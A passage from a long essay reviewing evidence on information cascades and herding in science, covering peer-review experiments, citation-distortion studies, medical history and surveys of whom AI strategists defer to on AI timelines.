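Copying can also correct people's own mistakes. *Learning Through Imitation* (Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues, 2026) compared two situations in which people chose repeatedly. Everyone had the same public data in both, but in one they could also see what others had chosen. Those choices added no information beyond the data, so a perfect reasoner would have ignored them. But people who could see them chose the best option more often.

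This is probably because people misread data in different ways, and the more popular choices are less affected by any one person's error. In one respect, research is more like this experiment than the urn game, because the evidence is often public and the hard part is interpreting it. A student who adopts the standard reading of a difficult dataset may well be correcting their own mistake. But if everyone misreads the data in the same way, imitation will make the error look better supported.

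### Eight versions of the same song chart

In the urn experiments, players guess whether an urn is A or B, and they find out which it is. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) studied a choice without a correct answer. They set up a website where 14,341 visitors could listen to 48 songs by little-known bands, rate them and download the ones they liked.

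The site assigned visitors at random to one of nine groups. One group saw only the names of the songs and bands, while the other eight also saw how often earlier visitors in their own group had downloaded each song. These eight "worlds" each began with no downloads and developed separately, so the researchers could compare how the same songs fared in each.

In the worlds where people could see the download counts, popular songs were more popular and unpopular ones less so. Different songs also succeeded in different worlds. Both effects were stronger in a second version of the experiment, which listed the songs in order of popularity instead of scattering them across a grid. Watts later gave the example of "Lockdown", which ranked 26th out of 48 among people who chose independently, but first in one world and 40th in another.

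Quality still mattered, if measured by how often people in the independent group downloaded a song. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the songs in between could finish almost anywhere. According to Watts, a song among the five best had only about a 50% chance of finishing in the top five.

In a follow-up with 12,207 participants, Salganik and Watts (2008) reversed the download counts partway through, so that the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. People acted on the false ranking, and most songs moved towards it. The effect was more persistent than a rational cascade should be, but the most appealing songs eventually recovered.

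*Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme and colleagues, 2012) reanalysed the song-chart data and divided each decision into two steps, choosing which song to play and deciding whether to download it. The download counts affected which songs people played, but made no material difference to whether they downloaded a song once they had heard it. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people suppressed their own judgement.

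If researchers behave similarly, an early essay's popularity would determine how many people read it and its rivals, but would have less effect on what careful readers thought of it. An excellent argument would then fail if nobody read it. In a standard cascade, by contrast, people override their own contrary signals. This difference suggests another test, in which researchers judge both a neglected paper and a famous one on the same question.

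The comparison with music is loose in other ways. Listeners chose within minutes, could download as many songs as they liked, and had nothing at stake. Unlike a field's adoption of a false claim, a song's unexpected popularity is not an error. But the experiment shows how little one can learn from a single outcome. Anyone who saw only the world in which "Lockdown" came first could have found reasons in the song for its success.

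### Reviewers who see other people's scores

Peer review offers a more direct test because it involves experts judging research. Experiments on it are still fairly rare, and Boudreau (2026) notes in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science* that causal investigation of scientific evaluation has been limited.

In *Social Influence among Experts*, Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues recruited 277 faculty members from seven US medical schools to judge 47 proposals in a competition for early-stage medical research. Each proposal had about nine reviewers, who first scored it from 1 to 8 on their own. Most then saw a range of scores attributed to other reviewers and could change their own. The researchers had made these scores up, and the whole range was always either above or below the reviewer's original score. The organisers based the awards only on the original scores.

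Reviewers changed 47% of their scores after seeing the invented ones. All but one of these changes were towards the invented scores, and 87% were by one point. A control group that saw no other scores could also revise its own, but it changed none of the 30.

The process was anonymous, so reviewers had little reason to fear looking foolish. They seem to have treated the other scores as evidence, which was reasonable given what they knew. In Times Higher Education's *Reviewers change their mind after hearing from 'peers'*, Teplitskiy says it is "generally good to take other opinions into account". If anything, the medical faculty gave the other scores too little weight, the same bias the students showed in the urn experiments. Unanimous disagreement from several experts usually justifies more than a one-point change half the time.

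Some reviewers were also less likely than others to change their scores. With other factors held constant, women changed their scores about 13 percentage points more often than men. The most highly cited tenth of reviewers changed theirs about 24 points less often than the rest. Yet highly cited reviewers' original scores were no closer to their colleagues' scores than other reviewers' were, and men's and women's were about equally close. If closeness to other reviewers is a fair measure of quality, the process gave more weight to highly cited reviewers without evidence that they judged better. They gained this influence by changing their scores less often, rather than by choosing first as leaders do in the binary model.

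In *Conservatism Gets Funded?*, Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2021) combined the data above with results from a second, higher-stakes experiment, run in a competition that awarded $250,000 in total for microbiome research. In it, 92 reviewers scored 50 proposals from 1 to 9. They then saw an invented range of scores (1–3, 4–6 or 7–9), chosen regardless of the score they had given, and explained why they had or hadn't changed their score.

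Across both experiments, reviewers lowered their scores by an average of 0.73 points after seeing lower ones, but raised them by only 0.46 after seeing higher ones. Lane and colleagues call this a negativity bias and argue that it favours safe proposals with few weaknesses over riskier ones with great strengths.

The evidence for this asymmetry is weaker than the evidence that reviewers respond to each other. Reviewers who give the top score can only see lower ones, so the full sample partly compares different kinds of reviewer. Among those who gave middling scores, and could have seen either higher or lower ones, the simplest comparison is a fall of 0.63 points against a rise of 0.56, a gap well within the margin of error. The gap widens when Lane and colleagues compare different reviews by the same person. If the bias is real, cascades of rejection, like the one in the example of the paper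 that went from journal to journal, should start more easily than cascades of approval. That would help explain why good new ideas struggle, but it wouldn't explain why fields adopt weak ones.

The reviewers' explanations bear on the objection that researchers publish their reasons. When reviewers saw lower scores, 85% of their comments concerned the merits of the proposal, such as its design or likely impact, compared with 74% after higher scores. One reviewer had given a proposal a 5, then lowered the score to 3 after seeing scores of 1–3 that the experimenters had invented. The reviewer criticised the applicants for not explaining how they would control for a confounding factor. That criticism may have been sound, but the reviewer made it after seeing the invented scores.

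A later reader would take that reviewer's specific, technical objection as an independent judgement. Published reasons can therefore provide less independent evidence than they appear to, even when every author has read the work and is sincere.

### Does the first speaker win?

These experiments created disagreement artificially. Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2020), in *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions*, tested for herding in real discussions at the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the main AI conferences. Typically, three or more reviewers read a paper separately and submitted their reviews. They then saw the authors' reply and each other's reviews, and discussed the paper online before senior reviewers made the decision.

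Stelmakh and colleagues tested whether the first person to speak in the discussion had undue influence. They chose 1,544 papers that seemed borderline and had received differing scores. For a random 755, they asked the most favourable reviewer to open the discussion and later asked the least favourable one to contribute. For the other 789, they reversed the order. Asking both reviewers was meant to keep the participants the same, so that only the order would differ. Nobody in the discussions knew about the experiment.

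The requests worked reasonably well. The most favourable reviewer opened 53% of discussions in the first group and 9% in the second. The opening reviewer's original score, on a six-point scale, averaged 4.0 in the first group and 2.8 in the second.

The conference accepted 21% of the papers in the first group and 25% in the other. If the first speaker had swayed the others, the first group should have had more acceptances, not fewer, though the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.12). The confidence interval runs from eight percentage points fewer acceptances in the first group to one point more. The requests changed whether the most favourable reviewer spoke first in only 44% of cases, so the effect of speaking first could be a little over twice as large as the difference between the groups. Even so, an advantage of more than two or three points from speaking first looks unlikely.

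Reviewers' scores moved closer together during the discussions, but by about the same amount in both groups. The opening speakers moved towards the average of the original scores, and the other reviewers' changes offset this, so the average hardly changed. Stelmakh and colleagues contrast their result with earlier experiments in which the first proposal predicted a group's decision. In two of those, participants decided for themselves who would speak first, so the first speaker may simply have been the most assertive.

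The trial's main limit as a test for cascades is that all the reviewers had written down their own judgements, and could read everybody else's, before anyone spoke. Their signals were already public, so the binary model predicts the result that Stelmakh and colleagues found. The trial also has two smaller limits. Senior reviewers later classed only 30% of the papers as borderline, though the discussions may have settled some of the others. Speaking second or third might also matter in ways the design could not detect.

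Convergence is not necessarily a sign of accuracy either. Stelmakh and colleagues describe an experiment from 2000 by Hofer and colleagues, in which pairs of reviewers assessed the quality of medical care. Discussion increased agreement within each pair, but not between pairs who had reviewed the same care. If discussion had led the pairs to the right answer, agreement between pairs should have increased too.

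### From the laboratory to a research field

The experiments show that people, including experts, will change a judgement because others disagree, even when they have no career reason to do so. They also suggest that people usually change it by less than they should. How either tendency works in a research field is less clear.

Players in the urn experiments knew how reliable everyone's signal was, including their own, whereas researchers have to guess. A newcomer who finds a famous argument unconvincing can't tell whether they have found a flaw or misunderstood it. They might copy others much more readily than a player who knows that her ball points to the correct urn two times in three.

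Researchers' signals are also less independent than separately drawn balls. People who rightly trust a crowd of independent guessers may be wrong to trust a research community in the same way.

In the urn experiments, players learned the answer after each round, so they had many chances to discover how far they could trust the crowd. Researchers who work on long-range questions may never learn the answers, and without them they can't tell from experience whether their field's consensus or its dissenters tend to be right. The grant reviewers are a better comparison, since nobody could tell them the true value of a proposal. They changed about half of their scores, which suggests that other people's scores can influence reviewers even without feedback. But each reviewer saw the other scores only once, so the experiment did not test whether a sequence of reviewers would converge on an early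 mistake.

Every laboratory player also had to choose, but a researcher who doubts the consensus can leave and work on something else. If the doubters leave, those who remain will agree more and more, even if nobody changes their mind.

The most serious difficulty is that private signals are not recorded outside the laboratory. Goeree and colleagues point out that, without knowing the signals, an observer could reconcile any sequence of choices with some version of rational behaviour. Suppose three researchers adopt an idea and a fourth rejects it. The fourth may have broken a cascade, but the rejection could also be rational. If the second and third researchers copy whenever the evidence is tied, their choices add no information to the first. A fourth researcher with an unfavourable signal then also faces tied evidence, and could reject the idea for that reason. To distinguish these possibilities,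 a historian would need to know what each researcher thought before looking at the others' choices, as well as who adopted the idea and when.

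## What citation records and medical history show

Researchers rarely record their private signals, but they leave a dated record of what they published and whom they cited, and doctors leave a record of the operations they performed. Readers can use these records to work out how an idea spread, how long it lasted and sometimes what evidence people had at the time.

### A claim about a muscle disease

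Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, traced one medical claim from its origin into grant applications. The claim is that muscle fibres in patients with sporadic inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, produce β-amyloid, and that this protein injures the fibres. β-amyloid is the protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease. At least 200 journal articles presented the claim as likely or established.

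Greenberg, a neurologist at Harvard, collected every English-language paper in the PubMed database up to October 2007 that discussed β-amyloid or its precursors in this disease. The 242 papers contained 675 citations to one another about the claim. He noted which papers contained original data on the claim and whether each citation was supportive, neutral or critical. A colleague checked 17% of the papers, including all those with original data.

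Of the ten papers with original data that explain most of what happened, four supported the claim, all from one laboratory. Two of these four probably reported mostly the same data without citing each other. Greenberg also faults the four papers for not counting the affected fibres and for using reagents that could not reliably distinguish β-amyloid from its precursor.

The other six papers weakened the claim. Three independent laboratories had examined 35 patients between them. They found no affected fibres in 28 patients and at most five in each of the other seven, although a typical biopsy contains thousands of fibres. Two of the six papers came from the same laboratory as the supportive ones. That laboratory had found β-amyloid's precursor in regenerating muscle in every other muscle disease it examined, and immune cells producing β-amyloid in other inflammatory muscle diseases.

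Later authors cited the four supportive papers about 200 times, or roughly 50 times each, and the six critical ones about 13 times, or roughly twice each. Nobody published a rebuttal of the critical findings. The laboratory that had found the immune cells cited other original data on β-amyloid 104 times but never cited that finding.

Greenberg counted citation paths, chains in which one paper cites a second, which cites a third, and so on. Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations grew sevenfold, to 636, while supportive paths grew 777-fold, to more than 220,000. The growth in paths is less alarming than it looks, because the paths reuse the same few hundred citations in different combinations. More importantly, 95% of all paths passed through four reviews written by one research group. No review mentioned the critical data, so an author who relied on reviews would not have known that contrary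 evidence existed.

Authors also stated some claims with more certainty as they repeated them. One early paper proposed that β-amyloid deposits "may represent early changes" in the disease. A later paper cited it while stating as fact that the deposits come first. Authors supported this claim with 37 citations, nine of them to papers that did not discuss the timing. Another laboratory found no β-amyloid or its precursor in three of five patients, and only a few affected fibres in the other two. Three later papers cited this result as confirmation.

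Greenberg tested how much the neglect of critical papers mattered by simulating a literature in which everyone who cited the supportive data also acknowledged the critical data available at the time. He then ranked the papers with the kind of algorithm search engines use to find authoritative web pages. All ten of the most authoritative papers in the real network supported the claim, but in the simulated network five of the six critical papers also became authorities.

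### How grants came to rest on it

Greenberg requested 27 grant proposals that the US National Institutes of Health had funded, and received the nine that seemed most relevant. Eight of them cited the literature selectively or presented hypotheses as facts. Of their 23 citations to original data on the claim, 20 went to supportive papers, two misrepresented a critical paper as supportive, and one acknowledged contrary findings. One proposal justified its focus on β-amyloid by stating that the protein's precursor accumulates early in the disease. It cited two papers for this, but one had offered it as a hypothesis and the other had called it likely.

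Contributors to an online forum later estimated that grants using the claim totaled about $10 million. From this figure and a rough model, they concluded that cascades might plausibly waste billions of dollars of research money a year, though they stressed how uncertain this was. The $10 million is tied to identifiable grants, but a grant that cites a doubtful claim may still pay for useful work. The larger figure depends on how common such claims are, which can't be determined from one case, particularly one that a critic chose to study.

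### Whether it was a cascade

Greenberg calls the belief "possibly an information cascade", and the history partly fits that description. Dozens of authors adopted a conclusion without data of their own, after seeing that others had. The seemingly broad support traced back to one laboratory, so readers who took it at face value were counting the same evidence more than once.

The cascade explanation doesn't fit the laboratory itself, because its members were the leaders and had no crowd to defer to when they set aside the unfavourable evidence they had. Commitment to their own theory seems a likelier reason, and the omission need not have been deliberate. In *The psychology of experimental psychologists*, a specialist in children's language disorders describes giving talks for a year or two that cited three twin studies with similar results and left out a fourth that contradicted them. The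 specialist had collaborated with the researchers behind the fourth study and knew its findings well, but noticed the omission only when writing a review.

Career incentives may have contributed too. Greenberg points out that funding agencies want a strong hypothesis based on current literature, so an applicant gains by repeating the accepted claim. Negative results, such as failing to find a protein, also leave researchers with little to write about afterwards.

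In theory, contrary data should easily overturn a cascade, but here they had been in print for about 12 years without doing so. Greenberg suggests that biomedical beliefs may therefore be less fragile than the theory implies. That may be right, but a paper that hardly anyone cites is not a public signal in the model's sense. The case is stronger evidence that published refutations can go unread than that readers resist them.

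Greenberg showed that the field's confidence that β-amyloid injures muscle did not come from weighing the available data. But a field can reach a true belief without weighing the data, and he did no experiments to test this one. Even if the belief spread through a cascade, his citation network can't establish that it was false.

### Thousands of claims at once

In *Microparadigms*, Rzhetsky, Iossifov and colleagues (2006) looked for similar dependence across molecular biology. They used software to extract statements about whether one molecule interacts with another, then arranged the statements about each pair into a chain in order of publication. The collection held 1.5 million statements from 150,000 articles in 78 journals, according to Ganguli's news report on the work, *Microparadigms in cell biology?*. Rzhetsky and colleagues compared these chains with simulated ones in which scientists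 ignored all earlier papers, sided with the majority or minority, or did something in between.

The most common pattern in practice was mild scepticism. Scientists gave their own data at least ten times as much weight as other people's findings, but earlier statements still swayed them, especially when most of those statements agreed. This behaviour was far from a cascade and resembled that of the students in the urn experiments, who also trusted their own evidence.

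Even so, Rzhetsky and colleagues calculated that earlier statements influenced later ones too much to give the literature its best chance of ending on the right answer. They could not tell how often it did, because chains of papers that agree with each other look much the same whether the first paper was right or wrong. About 95% of the statements reported that an interaction existed, and they found only two plausible explanations for the data: either fewer than 5% of the published results were false, or more than 90% were.

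Telling the two apart requires evidence that the literature has not influenced. Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2019), in *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*, compared published claims that a drug raises or lowers the activity of a human gene with measurements from an automated programme, in which robots had tested the effects of thousands of compounds on cells. They compared 51,292 claims from 3,363 articles and counted a claim as replicated if the robots' measurements showed an effect in the same direction.

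Among effects that held up across the robots' experimental conditions, claims from a single paper matched about 60% of the time, compared with about 50% by chance. Claims with very strong support, from about seven papers on average, did 45% better than chance, implying that a little over 70% matched. If the later papers had just copied the earlier ones, the extra support should not have raised the match rate. Some of the improvement probably came from researchers choosing to follow up claims that were already sound, but that choice also requires someone to judge a claim on its merits.

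Having many supporting papers helped less when a few authors dominated the work. Danchev and colleagues measured this dominance, which they called centralisation, for the 2,493 claims that had support from more than one paper and also held up across conditions. The odds of replication for claims from the most centralised community were 0.36 times those for claims from the least centralised. If a claim from the least centralised community had a 75% chance of replicating, one from the most centralised would have about a 52% chance. A claim with many supporting papers from a centralised community was about as likely to replicate as a claim from a single paper.

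Papers that shared authors agreed with each other 98.9% of the time, compared with 88.9% for papers by separate teams. Five papers from one group of collaborators therefore look more like one signal than five independent ones.

That doesn't make it a cascade, because a laboratory whose cells behave oddly can honestly get the same misleading result five times without anybody overriding their own evidence. Centralised groups did tend to share methods and draw on the same earlier papers, but when Danchev and colleagues included all these factors in one statistical model, centralisation and the amount of support accounted for most of the differences. The robots' readings are also noisy, and only 41% of the effects they measured held across conditions. Even so, a reader should discount repeated agreement within one group, whether its members copied each other or made the same mistake.

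### Where researchers put their attention

Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, studied attention instead of belief, using 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. They found that the most-cited papers become harder to displace as a field grows. They compared each field's 50 most-cited papers from one year to the next with a rank correlation, which is 1 if the order stays the same and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The correlation was 0.25 in fields publishing 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 in fields publishing 100,000.

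In a field with 1,000 papers a year, a paper that eventually reached the most-cited 0.1% typically took about nine years to get there, as readers found it and passed it on. In a field with 100,000 papers a year, such papers typically took less than a year, but a new paper was less likely to get there at all.

Chu and Evans suggest that overloaded readers make sense of new work by relating it to famous papers, so authors learn to present their work that way. New ideas also arrive so fast that they crowd each other out. Both processes resemble the song-chart experiment, in which download counts had more effect on which songs people played than on what they thought of them, and neither requires anyone to suppress a contrary opinion. A weak idea could remain prominent under these conditions because few people examine the alternatives.

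Chu and Evans raise a rival explanation in the paper's supplementary information. Researchers in a young field may try various approaches until they find a fruitful one, and the field may then grow because that approach works. Its famous papers would then stay famous on merit. Chu and Evans find that a field's size matters even after they allow for the passage of time, but concede that they can't rule this explanation out. They also find that veteran researchers cite the famous papers more often as their field expands, so newcomers replacing an older generation doesn't fully explain the pattern.

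Practical convenience can also keep researchers on familiar topics. *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored* finds that biologists neglect even highly promising human genes that they already have the technology to study. It lists possible reasons, including the amount of earlier research on a gene, the supply of reagents, grant support and the career prospects of junior scientists. A student who picks a well-studied gene because the laboratory can order antibodies for it is responding to payoff complementarity, and may privately think another gene is more important.

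Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe a recent example of this bunching in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*. They used a language model to identify papers that applied AI methods among 41.3 million published in six natural sciences between 1980 and 2025. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. But the AI papers as a group covered a narrower range. Hao and colleagues represented each paper as a point in a space where similar papers lie close together, and found that batches of AI papers spread 4.63% less from their centre than batches of other papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite each other.

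The difference of nearly 5% is between AI papers and the rest, so it does not show that science as a whole has narrowed by that much. AI papers made up only 0.75% of the total, and most date from before large language models. Hao and colleagues say they can't fully establish cause and effect. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) calls AI's net effect on scientific creativity theoretically ambiguous, since AI may make it easier to search near existing knowledge while making distant searches rarer.

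The bunching probably happened because researchers went where their tools worked. A topic's earlier impact and funding priority had almost nothing to do with how much AI research it attracted, whereas the amount of available data seemed to matter a good deal. If researchers had been following prestige or each other's judgement, a topic's earlier impact would probably have counted for more.

### The missing private signals

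Suppose a hundred authors cite one paper and two cite its rival. The hundred may have copied the reference from a review. They may have read both papers and found the first more convincing. Or they may have preferred the second but cited the first because its author was likely to review their next grant. A citation database would look the same in all three cases, because it records authors' choices but not their private signals.

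Collecting more papers does not help, because 41 million papers reveal no more about what their authors privately thought than 242 do. The statistical properties of the network don't help either. Greenberg notes that a few papers in his network attracted a very large share of the citations, as expected in a cascade. But any process that makes well-known papers better known would produce the same pattern, and so would real differences in quality.

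Greenberg read the papers in his study, so he could show that contrary data existed and that nobody had answered them. That makes it hard to believe that the authors had weighed the evidence and concluded that the claim was right. He still could not tell who had never heard of the contrary data and who had thought it wiser not to mention them, though he suspected that many were unaware.

Researchers have also tried to detect copied citations directly. *Detecting Invisible Triangular Citations in Biomedical Research* describes authors who learn about an original paper from a second paper and then cite only the original. The method compares the papers' wording and reference lists to find such cases. It could show that an author found a source second-hand, but not whether the author then read it or what they would have concluded without the second paper.

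Another way round the problem is to look for an event that changes one possible cause of agreement and leaves the others alone.

### When an eminent scientist dies

The early death of a leading scientist is close to such an event, because it ends the person's influence but leaves their published work in place. In research that Akerlof and Michaillat cite, Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin compared life-science fields that had lost a star scientist with similar fields that had not. The outsiders who moved into a field after the star's death drew on different earlier work.

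Azoulay and colleagues concluded that outsiders are reluctant to challenge a field's leader who is still alive. A cascade can't explain why these outsiders waited until the leader died. They probably had ideas of their own before the death and took them elsewhere, whether they feared a hostile review or a competition they would lose.

The study can't show that the stars had been wrong. A field may benefit from new approaches even when the old one was sound, and citations measure attention more directly than truth. The study also concerns fields with one dominant figure, where gatekeeping is most likely to matter. Still, it is better evidence for gatekeeping than any citation count is for cascades, because the timing of a death has little to do with the state of the field's evidence.

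### Tonsillectomy

Medical history offers a test of fragility, since it can show whether doctors dropped a treatment when fairly weak evidence against it appeared.

In 1992, Bikhchandani and colleagues offered tonsillectomy as a possible example of an information cascade. For decades, surgeons removed the tonsils of millions of children more or less routinely. They had adopted the operation without a controlled study or other definitive evidence. Most of these operations were unnecessary, and some children were injured or died. Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest that doctors may imitate each other when in doubt, since most can't keep up with the latest research.

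The rate also varied from place to place. In 1938, surgeons removed tonsils at half the national rate in some parts of England and at three times the national rate in others. Only local medical opinion seemed to explain the difference. In the late 1960s and the 1970s, the operation was six times as common in New England as in Sweden. Separate cascades could produce such differences.

Other explanations would also produce such regional differences. Burke, Fournier and Prasad (2009), in *Geographic variations in a model of physician treatment choice with social interactions*, attribute them to local influence among physicians, which can include more than inference from each other's choices. A surgeon who does an operation often may become better at it, and so be right to prefer it. A young doctor may do what the local hospital taught. In the simplest cascade model, a group adopts a practice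 entirely or not at all, whereas the regional rates differed by degree. That model could explain the rates only if each region contained many small groups of doctors, some in a cascade for the operation and some in a cascade against it.

In 1938, a committee of Britain's Medical Research Council described tonsillectomy as a "routine prophylactic ritual for no particular reason", yet surgeons were still performing it in large numbers thirty years later. That verdict should have raised doubts in any rational doctor who heard it and was only copying others. The operation later became less common, but by then antibiotics had given doctors another way to treat infected throats, and Bikhchandani and colleagues don't identify what changed doctors' minds. Of the signs of a cascade that they list, tonsillectomy clearly shows only one, arbitrary local variation. It's doubtful that the practice was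 fragile, and nobody knows how many doctors operated despite privately thinking the child was fine.

### Radical mastectomy

Radical mastectomy lasted even longer, despite stronger criticism. The American surgeon William Halsted popularised this treatment for breast cancer in the 1890s. He removed the breast, the chest muscles beneath it and the lymph nodes in the armpit, because he believed that the cancer spread outwards from the tumour in an orderly way and that a wider operation would catch more of it. He reported that the cancer returned near the site much less often in his patients than in other surgeons' patients. But he did not compare them with patients who had a smaller operation at the same hospital, and fewer local recurrences did not necessarily mean longer lives. Even so, his operation remained the standard treatment in the United States for most of a century.

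Contrary evidence appeared well before surgeons abandoned Halsted's operation. In the 1920s and 1930s the London surgeon Geoffrey Keynes treated patients with radium and much more limited surgery, and reported that they survived about as long as patients who had the radical operation. Neither his comparison nor Halsted's was randomised. Most American surgeons carried on as before, although if they had been in a simple cascade, resting on a few early reports, results of similar quality should have sent many of them back to their own judgement.

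Much stronger evidence finally settled the question. In 1971 a team under the American surgeon Bernard Fisher began assigning patients at random to radical mastectomy or to removal of the breast alone, with or without radiation. The patients who had the radical operation did not live longer, and a follow-up 25 years later still found no advantage. Some surgeons moved to less drastic operations while the trial was running, and by the early 1980s few in the United States still performed Halsted's.

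Several mechanisms described earlier could explain why this took so long. Halsted trained surgeons who later ran departments and trained others, much as in Akerlof and Michaillat's model. Surgeons whose patients died risked more blame if they had done less than the standard operation, which is the asymmetry behind reputational herding.

Surgeons' own experience could also mislead them. A surgeon who always performed the radical operation saw some patients survive, but never saw what would have happened to them after a smaller one. Experience therefore seemed to confirm the treatment, and thousands of surgeons could independently make the same mistake. The doctors in Zollman's model lacked data for the same reason. These surgeons could agree without suppressing their private signals, because their signals were wrong in the same direction. More independent judgement would not have corrected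 the mistake. Correcting it took a trial that deliberately gave some patients the treatment most American surgeons thought inferior.

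## Whom AI strategists defer to: surveys and insiders' accounts

Unlike Halsted's surgeons, most of the people who shaped AI strategy are still alive to be asked what they privately think. Many of them discuss online whom they trust and whether they trust them too much, and much of this discussion is on two websites, LessWrong and the EA Forum. The EA Forum serves *effective altruism*, a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good with their money and careers. The movement has supplied much of the field's staff and funding.

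### Three names each

In October 2022, Sam Clarke asked users of both forums whom they deferred to most, second-most and third-most on AI timelines (forecasts of when very advanced AI will arrive). *Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke, 2023) summarises the 91 responses. The two most common answers were the respondents themselves and Ajeya Cotra, who had written a long report on timelines for the foundation Open Philanthropy. Each came up at least twice as often as any other answer. Next came Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky, each roughly twice as popular as anyone below them. Giving higher-ranked choices more weight changed the order slightly but not the overall picture.

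Clarke thought that some of the people respondents named held views that depended on similar assumptions or arguments, and so counted Cotra, her report, Karnofsky and Christiano as one cluster. Clarke put Yudkowsky in another cluster with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded, and Kokotajlo in a category of his own. A respondent who named Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano might think that three experts had independently agreed, when much of their agreement came from the same analysis. That would be double counting, unless each of the three had checked the analysis separately. Clarke also suspected that some of the people named less often deferred to people in the main clusters, which would make influence more concentrated than the counts suggest.

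However, the names varied more than Clarke had expected, and more people relied on themselves. Respondents also deferred less than expected to Metaculus, a forecasting website, and to large surveys of AI researchers. So when they did defer, they mostly chose individuals known within their own community.

Anyone could take the survey, so the respondents may not have been typical even of forum users, let alone of people who work on AI strategy. They also didn't say how much weight they gave each name, so someone who adopted Cotra's forecast outright could have given the same answer as someone who changed their own forecast by only a year because of it.

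The popularity of the answer "myself" is especially hard to interpret. Clarke suggested that people with their own view might have been keener to respond, because having one is "cool". Clarke also pointed out that respondents may have disagreed about how much someone must check a view they took from others before it counts as an independent impression. A commenter suggested that the results might show whom people *claim* to defer to.

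One participant thought they had probably answered "inside view", the forums' term for an independent impression, but later doubted that they had one. They described a mixture of confusion, objections to other people's methods, and beliefs picked up from those around them. They wrote that Cotra's and Kokotajlo's dates had influenced them heavily, although they would have given those forecasts less weight if they were seeing them for the first time. If many of the people who named themselves had formed their views this way, the survey overstates how much independent judgement there was.

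These results are from 2022, and nobody seems to have repeated the question since. The field has grown a great deal, so a new survey might well produce different names. More recent surveys ask what people believe instead of whom they follow. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), 78% of AI experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the claim that advanced AI systems would tend to pursue certain sub-goals, such as self-preservation, whatever their final goals. Some of the others may have known the idea by another name. But if most AI experts had never encountered one of the field's basic arguments, most of the people who had examined it probably belonged to the community that already used it.

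### "Something went wrong, epistemically"

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, raised this problem two years before Clarke's survey. He discussed it in *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), a long interview for 80,000 Hours, which gives careers advice to effective altruists. In its summary, 80,000 Hours acknowledges that the case for working on AI had motivated millions of dollars of donations and many career changes. Garfinkel thought the classic arguments, mainly those in Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, had received too little scrutiny for that level of investment, though he still considered AI safety a high priority.

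In *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, an online Q&A, a reader asked whether people had all just deferred to each other about AI risk. Garfinkel replied, "I feel that something went wrong, epistemically", but he wasn't sure what. He remembered that a few years earlier, people around him thought that the danger was very high, that advanced AI would probably come soon and suddenly, and that all existing criticisms were weak. Some wondered whether to start a PhD in machine learning, since it might be too late by the time they finished. He thought average views had become considerably less extreme in the three years before the podcast interview came out.

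Garfinkel doubted that new evidence fully explained the change in views, because many of the arguments that had changed people's minds could have appeared more than a decade earlier, and some had. He reasoned that people must have made a mistake even if the newer, calmer views were wrong, since the mistake would then just be more recent. He thought people had deferred too much and had put too little effort into criticising the arguments in the years just after *Superintelligence*. He also thought they had underestimated how uncertain and optimistic some prominent people were, and that newcomers with less gloomy views had probably shifted the average. He ended by saying that he was still confused.

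Misreading prominent people matters for the cascade explanation. Anyone could see that a well-known researcher had chosen to work on AI risk, but the researcher might have made that choice thinking a catastrophe was 5% likely or 90% likely. If the researcher believed the lower figure, a newcomer who inferred the higher one would be deferring to a view the researcher didn't hold.

Max Daniel, who knew the same community, mostly didn't recognise Garfinkel's description. Daniel thought that the main views of 2020 were already discernible in 2016, that few people had made major changes to their views, and that opinions varied enormously even within the Future of Humanity Institute. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, said his experience was closer to Garfinkel's. All three accounts are personal impressions recalled from memory, and Garfinkel warned that his might be exaggerated. If Daniel's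 is more accurate, there was no uniform opinion for a cascade to explain.

Daniel did agree that some of the deference had been unhealthy. He recalled people in 2016 and 2017 analysing brief, cryptic remarks that reached them third-hand from some presumed authority. One rumour was that "people at OpenAI had short timelines", though it was unclear who these people were or how short their timelines were. A rumour like this has much the same effect as the fallible review article described earlier.

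Garfinkel had suggested in one of his slides that if people had only recently noticed important problems with the classic arguments, they should also doubt their ability to assess new ones. Wei Dai, a longtime LessWrong contributor, objected that people there had noticed many of the problems earlier, and linked to some of his own old posts. Garfinkel agreed that Robin Hanson and Katja Grace, among others, had written good critiques more than a decade before.

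As in Greenberg's β-amyloid case, the objections were in print, but most people either hadn't read them or weren't persuaded. Garfinkel credited a 2018 post by Christiano, one of the names in Clarke's survey, with changing many minds about whether AI progress would be sudden, although he saw no reason why somebody couldn't have written it in the mid-2000s. The post may have been better than the earlier critiques. Readers may also have taken the objection more seriously because it came from Christiano, in which case deference would have helped to correct views that it had helped to spread.

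### How much weight to give Yudkowsky

Garfinkel returned to the subject in 2022, after Yudkowsky had begun to say publicly that AI was almost certain to kill everyone. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, he argued that people should give Yudkowsky's estimate no more weight than that of any other intelligent person who has thought about AI risk for a long time. He worried that a few prominent thinkers were frightening people more than the arguments justified, partly through what he called "deference cascades", and that newcomers were especially vulnerable because they didn't know how much opinions varied.

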